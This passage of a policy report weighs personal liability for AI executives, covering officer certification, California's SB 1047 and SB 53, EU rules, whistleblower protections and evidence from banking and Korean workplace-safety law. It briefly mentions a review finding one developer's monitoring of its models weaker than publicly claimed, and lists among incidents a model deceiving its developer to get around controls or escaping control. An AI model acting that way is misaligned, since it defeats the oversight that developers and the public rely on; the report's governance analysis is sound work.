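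Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. An officer who certifies a financial report knowing that it does not meet the law's requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years.

Officer certification punishes a false statement, whereas the British regime punishes poor management of an assigned responsibility. Abarca signed a statement that SABIS was ready, and he may well have believed it. A law against knowingly false certificates would have cleared him, but he failed the British regime's reasonable-steps test.

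Proving what an officer knew can be hard even when the fraud is enormous. In 2003 prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, with certifying false accounts. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Certification needs no regulator to approve managers, and it makes an executive consider a specific claim. The part of section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about controls is especially useful, because an executive who has signed it will find it harder to explain why they weren't told about a problem. California's SB 53 already penalizes a developer for materially false statements about risk. Adding an officer's signature, and a penalty for that officer, would be a fairly small change.

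### Traces in AI laws

In 2024, California nearly required AI developers to name the senior staff responsible for safety compliance. Early drafts of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, required a chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the developer was complying. Critics said that this threatened engineers and founders with prison. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that they had misrepresented it, since perjury requires a deliberate lie. He still replaced the perjury penalty with civil ones that August. The final bill kept the senior officer's signature and also required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

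SB 53, which California passed a year later, has neither provision. It requires large developers to describe their "internal governance practices", which they could do without naming anyone.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The Act set no penalty for them and did not require the developer to give their names to the state.

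The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes into the most detail. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is effective. They must also give the people they assign enough money, staff and information to do the job.

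The code's list of roles is much like a bank's responsibilities map, but a manager who neglects an assigned role faces no penalty under the AI Act, which fines only the provider. The list could still help an investigator, because it should produce a document showing who was supposed to be in charge.

### Who wants a senior manager regime for AI

Few people have proposed a full senior manager regime for frontier developers. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in 2023 and again in 2025 that would require any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have a designated AI officer. The officer would be responsible for ensuring that the business used AI safely and without bias. The bill would treat a shop with a chatbot much like a company training a frontier model, and it has no equivalent of the reasonable-steps test.

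Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has suggested that AI companies adopt the "three lines of defence" that banks use. Managers handle the risks in their own business areas, separate risk staff challenge them, and internal auditors check both. This would make roles clearer, but the bank TSB had all three lines and hired consultants who wrote more than 40 reports, and its 2018 IT migration still failed. Without a penalty for neglecting a role, the structure depends on people taking it seriously.

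In 2020 four law professors, Dirk Zetzsche, Douglas Arner, Ross Buckley and Brian Tang, argued that personal responsibility regimes were the best way to keep humans in charge of AI in finance. Sheldon Mills, who led a review for the FCA, wrote in July 2026 that in a technological arms race, personal accountability could discourage firms from pursuing "growth at all costs" and treating penalties as just another expense, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). Mills was writing about financial firms, but frontier developers are in such a race too. His argument is plausible, though it assumes that personal penalties are large or likely enough to worry an executive, and Abarca's fine was neither large nor likely.

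### How the regime applies to banks that use AI

British regulators already apply the regime to AI inside financial firms. In 2022 they asked whether firms should name a senior manager specifically for AI, and most of the feedback was against it, according to DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update*. Instead, whoever runs a business area is accountable for the AI in it. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) gives the example of a manager in charge of retail lending, who is accountable for the AI that makes lending decisions even if nobody has told them about it.

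It is less clear what such a manager has to do. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about AI, and asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers. Lawyers at Addleshaw Goddard illustrate the difficulty with a manager who approves an AI tool that did well in testing, despite advice that it might sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the wait for a decision from a month to two days and treats 95% of customers at least as well as before, but fails the other 5% badly. The lawyers think the manager has strong arguments against personal blame, but that this is open to dispute.

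The FCA's *The Mills Review* found that the regime still works well where people remain in control, but comes under strain as AI systems move from supporting decisions to making them. The FCA has since published examples of good and poor practice in October and its expectations for AI agents in November. It reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible when agents act, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). David Rundle, a lawyer at the firm BCLP, complained that the October examples did little to clarify what regulators expect, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Managers may end up learning this through enforcement. The FCA has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms, and lawyers expect a crackdown, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

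A frontier developer's public releases would be an easier case than a bank's automated lending, because a person still makes a single decision to release a model and has many test results to consult. Internal use is harder because, if a model works for days with little supervision, a manager could have approved its task without approving any of the steps that did the damage. The reasonable-steps test would then have to focus on the limits the manager set and how closely staff monitored the model.

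### Would it work for a frontier developer?

Banks' complaints about box-ticking are well founded, and TSB is a good example. Every executive had to complete a checklist and sign a statement that their department was ready. The statements were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS. The paperwork did not stop the migration, but it gave the PRA a signed statement to compare with what Abarca had checked. A frontier developer would need to name perhaps ten people, so it could avoid the thousands of annual assessments that banks complain about. It would do better to have each of them write down what they had checked and what still worried them than to have them sign a standard form.

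The lack of a licensing regulator is a more serious obstacle. Regulators can insist on approving a bank's managers because the bank needs permission to operate, but nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model. Still, approval may not be essential, since Britain plans to replace it with notification for some posts. A law could require developers to send a regulator the names and responsibilities of their senior managers, and let courts ban those who failed badly, as British courts already do with company directors.

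A regulator would still have to investigate. The amended RAISE Act creates a possible candidate in New York, an office for frontier AI inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already requires a bank's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security to sign an annual statement on whether the bank complied with cybersecurity rules. It has experience holding named people responsible for what they sign, although it would have to hire staff who could evaluate a frontier model.

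The regulator would also need rules to enforce, since a manager can be held accountable only if the firm has broken one. Naming a manager under SB 53 would mostly make someone accountable for missing documents. The regime would do more if the law also required specific safety tests, or required developers to keep their promises about testing.

Frontier models also change faster than firms must update their records of who is responsible for what. Since April 2026, British firms have had up to six months to tell regulators about changes to their responsibilities maps, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*. A frontier developer could release several models and reorganise its safety team in that time. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the company's preparedness team still existed. A developer should therefore have to report changes within days, which would not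 be difficult with so few people to name.

It would also help to assign responsibility by kind of decision instead of by model or team. One manager could be responsible for all internal use of unreleased models, whatever they are called and whichever team runs them. That manager would have to make sure somebody tracked every small permission, such as network access for one experiment, and could withdraw it.

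## Protecting and paying the insiders who report danger

The PRA could fine Carlos Abarca because it had the letter he relied on and the statement he signed. A frontier developer's equivalent documents stay inside the company unless the company or an employee discloses them. Without disclosure, it makes little difference whether the law would punish the company, its chief executive or a named manager, because nobody outside knows there is anything to punish. This is the best argument for improving access to information before deciding whom to hold liable. Better detection also allows smaller penalties to deter violations.

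### What reviewers found in Anthropic's private report

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They had read the company's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

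The reviewers saw the examples because Anthropic let them. To its credit, the company did not use its power to veto or redact their review. It was less open the next month, when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

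A developer with more to hide could refuse to let reviewers in. An employee already has access and can call a regulator without the company's permission, but may lose their job, shares and future work for doing so. The law can ban retaliation, make contracts that buy the employee's silence unenforceable, or provide for paying the employee for the information. OpenAI's history shows why a ban on retaliation is not enough on its own.

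### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred employees from revealing that it existed. William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned that February, later described the terms to a Senate committee, in testimony quoted by San Francisco Public Press: "You would lose all the equity you had in the company".

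Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, though he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. They bore Altman's signature, though he may not have read every clause. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from their promises.

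A ban on retaliation would have done little for Kokotajlo, who had already decided to leave. The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because nobody leaving the company could be sure it wouldn't.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not fix this, in a passage quoted by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If that failed, they wanted staff to be free to go public. They also said that ordinary whistleblower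 law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

The following month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting to the government. An SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct the reporting of possible securities violations. The SEC does not appear to have taken any public action against OpenAI over the complaint.

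In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with a hotline that staff can use anonymously. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of May 2025, staff could report breaches anonymously, and the company promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. That promise covers more speech than California law does, but Anthropic can change the policy.

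### California's rules, clause by clause

SB 53 added whistleblower rules to California's Labor Code that took effect in January 2026. They give the strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definitions published by FindLaw list four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, causing death, injury or loss of property
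- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

It is unclear how many employees this covers, and a court may have to decide. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, points out that anyone who works on information security arguably addresses the risk of stolen weights. A narrower reading would cover only the safety team, or even just the part of it that works on catastrophic risks.

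Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a violation of the law, or a catastrophic risk that creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information shows one of these, but does not have to be right. The report can go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The press is not on the list, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

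The developer cannot retaliate against a covered employee for such a report, or make or enforce a contract that prevents one. This would stop a company from using an agreement like OpenAI's to prevent an employee from reporting to the Attorney General, but it would not prohibit an agreement that only banned public criticism. San Francisco Public Press notes that the law does not mention taking back shares, so an employee would have to persuade a court that a threat to take them back amounted to preventing a report.

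Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. They must update the person who reported each month on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. The engineer in the earlier example of many hands could use this channel to get the doubt about the test to the board. But if the release were a week away, a quarterly report might reach the board too late.

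Reports may not stay anonymous. LawAI notes that few people may have access to the channel, which would make it easier to guess who wrote a report, and that the law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to find out. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but must meet the higher standard of "reasonable cause" to sue if the company identifies and punishes them.

The rules for lawsuits help employees more. According to the text at FindLaw, an employee need only show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This could matter a great deal in cases like that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher OpenAI fired in 2024. He linked his dismissal to a memo he had sent to directors about the company's poor security. OpenAI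 accused him of leaking information and denied that the memo was the reason.

A judge can also grant an injunction while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the rules. The judge must consider whether refusing would discourage other employees from speaking up. An injunction stays in force during an appeal. Employees who win can recover their legal fees.

LawAI puts the state's fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Lawsuits would therefore have to provide most of the deterrence, but Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the statute for not specifying back pay, compensation or punitive damages.

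### Does the law protect too few people?

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, advisers and board members. Legislators removed these groups in early September 2025, days before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that third-party auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) would therefore be unprotected. That would include outside reviewers like METR's. An expert panel convened by Governor Newsom had wanted to protect contractors as well as employees.

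SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before any harm occurs, as long as it could become a catastrophe. Its list of critical safety incidents determines which employees are covered, not what they can report. California's general whistleblower law also protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, because it covers reports of illegal acts. San Francisco Public Press reports that, apart from predicted catastrophes, SB 53 protects employees only after someone has been hurt, which makes the law sound weaker than it is.

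Suppose an engineer outside the safety team learns that the company skipped a test promised in its published framework. Breaking the framework violates SB 53, so the law protects the engineer who reports it to the Attorney General. If the company had never promised the test, the engineer would not have that protection. A developer that promises less therefore reduces what most of its staff can safely report.

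The threshold for catastrophic risk is the most serious weakness. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas New York's general law protects someone who reports a substantial danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. A safety researcher who feared that a model might shut down one hospital's network could struggle to show that more than 50 people would die or be seriously injured. Even for larger dangers, the researcher would have to estimate the size of an accident that had never happened, and the company's lawyers would probably dispute the estimate.

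Defenders of the final text worry about abuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would let some use the law unfairly against companies, and that companies had trade secrets to protect. Business groups told the committee that California law already protected people who report illegal or unsafe practices, and that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk.

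SB 53 does not protect leaks to the press, which weakens the argument about trade secrets. The law covers reports to officials and people inside the company, and it exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from California's public records law. Trade secrets are also a poor reason to leave out contractors who already know them. The business groups are right that a vague standard could produce weak claims, but a lower threshold can be specific. For example, a law could protect anyone who reports that a developer skipped a required test, however many people the model might hurt.

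Who reads the report also matters. LawAI warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a danger breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports starting in January 2027. Until then, the public will not know how many employees have used the new rules. No court appears to have ruled on them.

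### A stalled federal bill and a broader European law

In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would cover more people, including contractors and former employees. Those covered could report security lapses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to Congress or federal agencies. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back and twice the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

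MeriTalk reported that a Republican and a Democrat would lead a matching bill in the House. Later, 22 groups urged the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support the legislation, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. As of June 2026, the Senate bill was still in that committee.

The European Union has extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act, with effect from August 2026. The directive protects contractors, shareholders, job applicants and whistleblowers' relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Because the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, an employee can report a failure to do so as a breach of the law, without having to show that the failure could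 kill 50 people. The Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reports in November 2025.

However, most frontier developers do most of their work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to EU regulators, but would probably still have to rely on American law if the company fired them.

| Law | People covered | What they can report | Where they can take it outside the company | Reward |
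|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees in safety roles, and all employees for violations of the act | Catastrophic risks and violations of the act | State Attorney General, federal authorities | None |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees, contractors | Security lapses, illegal acts, badly handled dangers | Congress, federal agencies | None |
| EU directive | Anyone with a work connection, and some relatives | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Authorities, and the public in some cases | None |
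| SEC programme | Anyone with original information | Violations of securities law | SEC | 10% to 30% of penalties collected |

### Paying for information

Since 2010, Congress has required the SEC to reward people whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC has paid out more than $2 billion, including nearly $279 million to one person in 2023. An employee of an AI company could apply if the company had misled investors about safety, but would get nothing for reporting a dangerous model if investors already knew about the danger.

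Some of the best evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud comes from a 2010 article by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where someone who reports fraud against the government can claim part of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

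Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The researchers could also count only frauds that somebody had exposed. But the gap is large, and the whistleblowers they could identify had a strong case for compensation, because in 82% of these cases the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different duties.

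Copying the SEC's formula into SB 53 would achieve very little. The act's maximum penalty is too low to trigger an SEC award, and 30% of it would be only $300,000. An engineer with millions of dollars in shares would be risking far more. Applied to an EU fine of $330 million, the same formula would produce a reward of between $33 million and $99 million, which would interest even a well-paid researcher.

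Linking the reward to the penalty can also discourage early reporting. If an employee reports a skipped test early enough for the company to run it before release, there may be no penalty and therefore no reward. Waiting until after an accident could pay much more. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, but an AI regulator might do better to pay a fixed amount for a verified report of a skipped test, whether or not the report leads to a fine.

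### Whether reports change what companies do

Exposing a problem helps deter the next one only if the company changes its behaviour. In 2017 the accounting researcher Jaron Wilde studied companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with the US government after alleging financial misconduct. Compared with similar companies, these companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive about avoiding tax, and the effect lasted at least two years. Some may have improved because they had been behaving unusually badly before the complaint. Still, the result suggests that a company can become more careful without a large public penalty.

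In a 2021 article, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that employees made more complaints about workplace safety when state unemployment benefits became more generous. Such benefits reduce the cost of being fired but have little direct connection to whether a workplace is dangerous, so the finding is good evidence that fear of losing income keeps people quiet. Workplace safety is also closer to AI safety than accounting fraud is.

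Unemployment benefits would mean little to a researcher with several million dollars in unvested shares, which the company normally cancels when someone leaves. A law would have to protect those shares as well as the salary to have a similar effect at a frontier developer. An injunction that quickly reinstated the employee could do this if it also let the shares keep vesting.

### When the chief executive goes looking for the whistleblower

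In 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters about a senior employee whom its chief executive, Jes Staley, had recently brought in. The letters also questioned Staley's part in the hiring. Staley asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written one of them. He stopped when colleagues told him this was inappropriate, but tried again a few weeks later, mistakenly believing he now had clearance. The bank never identified the writer.

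In May 2018 the two British regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job. The regulators relied on the rule that he must act with due skill, care and diligence, and found that he should have stayed out of the matter because he had a conflict of interest. They did not have to prove that anyone had suffered retaliation. New York's Department of Financial Services fined Barclays another $15 million over the same episode.

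Under SB 53, a chief executive who searched for the author of an anonymous safety report would face no personal penalty, and the company might also escape punishment if the search failed. A senior manager regime for AI could close this gap by making one named executive responsible for the reporting channel and forbidding other executives to interfere with it.

Personal liability can also make insiders less willing to report, because the people who know most about a safety failure often helped to cause it. Suppose a head of safety signs off on a test and later realises it was badly designed. Telling a regulator could prevent a disaster, but under a senior manager regime it would also give the regulator evidence that they had not taken reasonable steps.

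Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, told American authorities how the Swiss bank helped its clients evade tax. UBS paid $780 million to settle the case. Birkenfeld went to prison for his own part in the scheme, after prosecutors said he had held back information about his biggest client. In 2012, soon after his release, the IRS awarded him $104 million.

Few engineers would accept prison in the hope of such an award. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against a covered employee who comes forward, but it does not stop a prosecutor from charging that employee. A regulator could promise a lower penalty to a manager who reports their own mistake early and completely, and keep the full penalty for one who conceals it.

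## Whether executives act more safely when personally exposed

The arguments for punishing individuals all assume that executives become more careful when they have something of their own to lose. A promise of leniency, for example, only matters to managers who fear the full penalty. Nobody appears to have published a study that tests this assumption at an AI company, and none of the frontier AI laws in California, New York or the EU penalizes executives, so the evidence has to come from studies of bankers, factory owners and accountants.

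### Bankers and their wives' money

After the American Civil War, shareholders in national banks had double liability, meaning that if the bank failed, they lost their investment and could also owe its creditors up to the face value of their shares. A bank's president had to own some shares, so his household's wealth was at risk, traditionally including much of what his wife had brought to the marriage. But the New England states had passed laws, mostly in the 1840s and 1850s, that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors if the couple married afterwards. Two presidents of similar banks in the same state could therefore have very different amounts to lose, because one had married before the law passed and the other after.

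In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied banks between 1867 and 1880, when marital property laws limited the personal liability of bankers who married after the laws passed. Banks run by these managers borrowed more relative to their capital than banks whose managers had married earlier. They were also slower to admit losses and did more risky and fraudulent lending. In the Long Depression, which began in 1873, their capital and deposits shrank more. The differences were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most.

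This is probably the best evidence that personal exposure makes executives more careful, because it measures what banks did and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the law. However, men who married later were presumably younger on average, and inexperience could explain some of the bad loans, though it would not easily explain why the effect grew with the amount of liability removed. Some men may also have chosen when or whom to marry with the law in mind.

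The New England bankers' liability also differed from most modern penalties in that creditors did not have to prove that a banker had been careless or had known anything was wrong. If the bank failed and could not pay its debts, its shareholders owed the money. A penalty is much less certain when a regulator has to show that a manager failed to take reasonable steps.

Other banking history suggests that owners also respond to personal exposure. *Extended liability at early American banks* found that moving from limited to double liability changed how much banks in New York and Pennsylvania borrowed. Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter, Arthur Korteweg and Peter Koudijs compared about 4,200 state banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had only limited liability got into distress 29% more often than those whose shareholders could lose more than they had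 invested. This supports the case for punishing companies, since it suggests that shareholders who stand to lose enough can make a bank safer. But many of these banks were small, and their shareholders could watch the managers more closely than an ordinary investor in a technology company can.

### Prison for Korean chief executives

South Korea's law is much harsher. The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021, translated into English by the Korea Legislation Research Institute) aims to prevent serious accidents by punishing those who violate their safety duties and cause casualties, including "responsible managing officers", which in practice usually means the chief executive. The officer must set up a working safety system and give it enough money and staff. If a worker dies because the officer failed to do so, the officer faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won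 (about $750,000), and the company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won.

The act took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 staff and in January 2024 for those with 5 to 49.

Korean courts have been lenient under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, even though its penalties look severe enough to frighten a chief executive. The first 22 verdicts were all guilty, but only three sent a chief executive to prison, according to Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences*. Judges can suspend prison sentences of up to three years, so the Act's one-year minimum does not guarantee prison time.

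In August 2025 the research service of South Korea's parliament published a survey of all 1,252 cases under the act. Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee* gives its main figures, some of them alongside the figures for ordinary criminal cases:

| | Cases under the act | Ordinary criminal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Acquittals | 10.7% | 3.1% |
| Suspended sentences | 85.7% | 36.5% |
| Still under investigation | 73% | – |
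| Average fine | 72.8 million won (about $55,000) | – |

The longest sentence so far followed a fire at the battery maker Aricell in June 2024, which killed 23 workers, 18 of them foreigners. A district court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, to 15 years. An appeals court cut this to four years after acquitting him of charges about emergency exits, and the Supreme Court upheld that sentence in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean top court finalizes 4-year sentence for battery maker CEO* (2026). Park's son, the chief operating officer, got seven years, and the company was fined about $602,000. *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (Jung, 2026) reports that the ruling found Aricell had failed to deal with the explosion risks of making lithium batteries.

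A month later, a court in Gunsan gave the former head of the steelmaker SeAH Besteel a two-year sentence, suspended for three years. Five workers had died at the company's Gunsan plant since the act took effect, four of them within ten months, according to *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’* (Kim Dong-wook, 2026). The former plant manager, whom prosecutors had charged under the ordinary workplace safety law, got the same sentence. If that is typical, the new act adds little to the punishment but reaches someone more senior.

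The most powerful person in a business can also escape liability under the act. A quarry run by the Sampyo group collapsed two days after the act came into force. Prosecutors said the chairman had ordered or tolerated a dangerous digging method to produce more stone. A court acquitted him in February 2026 because it found too little evidence of this. Asia Business Daily notes that the company had a separate chief executive at the time.

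### Did fewer Korean workers die?

South Korea applied the act to larger workplaces first, so smaller ones provide a rough comparison group for 2022 and 2023. If fear of prison prevented deaths, deaths should have fallen faster at the larger workplaces.

In 2023 deaths fell by 7.1% to 598, but the labour ministry attributed the fall to workplaces with fewer than 50 staff, which the act did not yet cover, and pointed to a slump in construction, according to Kim Ji-hwan (2024). The parliamentary survey of August 2025 found no significant fall in deaths except at workplaces with 5 to 49 staff. The act had covered those for only a year and a half by then, and deaths at small workplaces were already falling before the act covered them.

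The comparison is crude. The act may have made some small workplaces safer before it applied to them, because large companies are also responsible for many of their subcontractors' workers and small firms knew that it would soon cover them. A construction slump also reduces deaths wherever there is less building. It is therefore hard to rule out a modest benefit, but a large one should have been visible at the companies whose chief executives were exposed first.

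Worker deaths then fell sharply, from 457 in the first nine months of 2025 to 366 in the same period of 2026, the lowest figure since the current statistics began in 2022. NewsTomato's *3분기 산재 사망 첫 300명대…'역대 최저'* (2026) reports that the government had declared "war" on industrial accidents and tightened inspections. Construction deaths fell by 60, to 150. Kim Yong-hoon's *산재 사망 20% 줄었는데 제조업은 ‘역주행’* (2026) reports that manufacturing deaths rose by 13, to 132, after some very large accidents, and that the increase was 31% at manufacturers with 50 or more staff.

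The timing weakens the case that the threat of prison caused the improvement, because chief executives of large companies had already faced that threat for four years, whereas the inspections were new. A supporter of the act could reply that personal liability works only once inspectors are likely to find violations, so the improvement required both measures. The figures are consistent with either explanation, and a single good year may be partly luck.

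Korea's law has a severe maximum penalty, but investigations have been slow and most sentences suspended, so it has not really tested severe personal punishment. In the parliamentary survey, at most about one in seven of those sentenced went to prison, and most cases had not reached a verdict. Supporters of punishing executives can fairly say that nobody has tried it properly. But judges seem reluctant to imprison a chief executive for an accident in a factory he may rarely have visited, and that reluctance may be a lasting feature of such laws. Judges in California might be equally reluctant to imprison the head of a popular AI company.

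Some Korean companies responded to the act with paperwork. Soon after it took effect, Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reported a complaint from someone in the industry that everyone on site was busy preparing documents to protect the boss. This is one early anecdote, though it resembles British banks' complaints about their own regime.

Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, offer a theoretical reason for the disappointing results. In their game-theory model, making executives more liable does not guarantee fewer accidents, because the effect depends on how much control executives have over workers. The head of a steel company cannot personally supervise every crane. The head of a frontier developer has much more direct control over a public release, so personal liability might work better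 there than in a factory. Internal use is more like the factory, because staff may grant a model many small permissions.

### What bankers say about being accountable

Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime began in July 2018 with the largest banks. Like the British regime, it required banks to assign responsibilities to named senior people. Banks also had to hold back part of an executive's bonus for years and cut it if the executive neglected those responsibilities. The regulator could disqualify an executive but could not impose the kind of personal fine that Carlos Abarca paid in Britain.

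Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, surveyed executives and the people who reported to them, and interviewed 41 of them at 15 organisations. They concluded that the regime made senior executives feel more accountable and therefore behave more diligently and deliberately. Early results suggested that people formally registered as accountable felt this most strongly. Sheedy also found that feeling more accountable was not associated with excessive stress, which is evidence against the common warning that such rules make senior jobs unbearable.

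Executives may have a reason to tell researchers that they have become more careful, and people often believe this of themselves even without such a reason. Interviewing their subordinates helps a little, since subordinates see some of what their bosses do. But the study did not measure whether the banks made fewer bad loans or mistreated fewer customers. The regime also began in 2018, just as a public inquiry into misconduct at Australian banks was holding televised hearings. The inquiry ended the careers of several senior people, which could have made any banker more careful. *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) was suitably cautious in saying that the regime was working "for now".

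The first big test of Australia's accountability regime for bank executives was disappointing. In 2019 the country's financial crime agency accused Westpac of breaking anti-money-laundering rules more than 23 million times. The bank paid a penalty of A$1.3 billion and its chief executive left. The banking regulator investigated whether Westpac or its executives had breached the accountability regime, but closed the case in 2021 without acting against anyone.

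The PRA evaluated the British regime in December 2020, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed said that the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. But the firms had reason to answer positively, because the PRA was their regulator and had helped to design the regime. TSB's migration failed two years after the regime began, even though the bank had given Abarca clear written responsibility for it.

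These surveys show that managers notice when their names are on a list, and many say they ask more questions and keep better records. Neither study measured whether those questions prevent disasters.

### What companies did after executives had to sign

Accounting researchers can check what executives did because public companies publish their accounts. In 2008 Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys published a study of American companies before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made chief executives certify financial reports. They looked at two ways executives can make profits appear higher. One is optimistic accounting, such as assuming that nearly every customer will pay. The other is changing the business itself, by cutting research spending or offering discounts that bring next quarter's sales forward.

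Optimistic accounting had grown steadily since 1987 but fell after the act. Executives had been making fewer business changes just to improve the accounts, but then began making more. They seem to have moved from a kind of manipulation that could now get them prosecuted to one that was mostly legal and may have done their companies more harm.

Comparing the years before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cannot isolate the effect of making executives certify financial reports. The act also created a new regulator for auditors and tightened rules on internal controls, and it followed the Enron and WorldCom scandals, which would have made executives nervous anyway.

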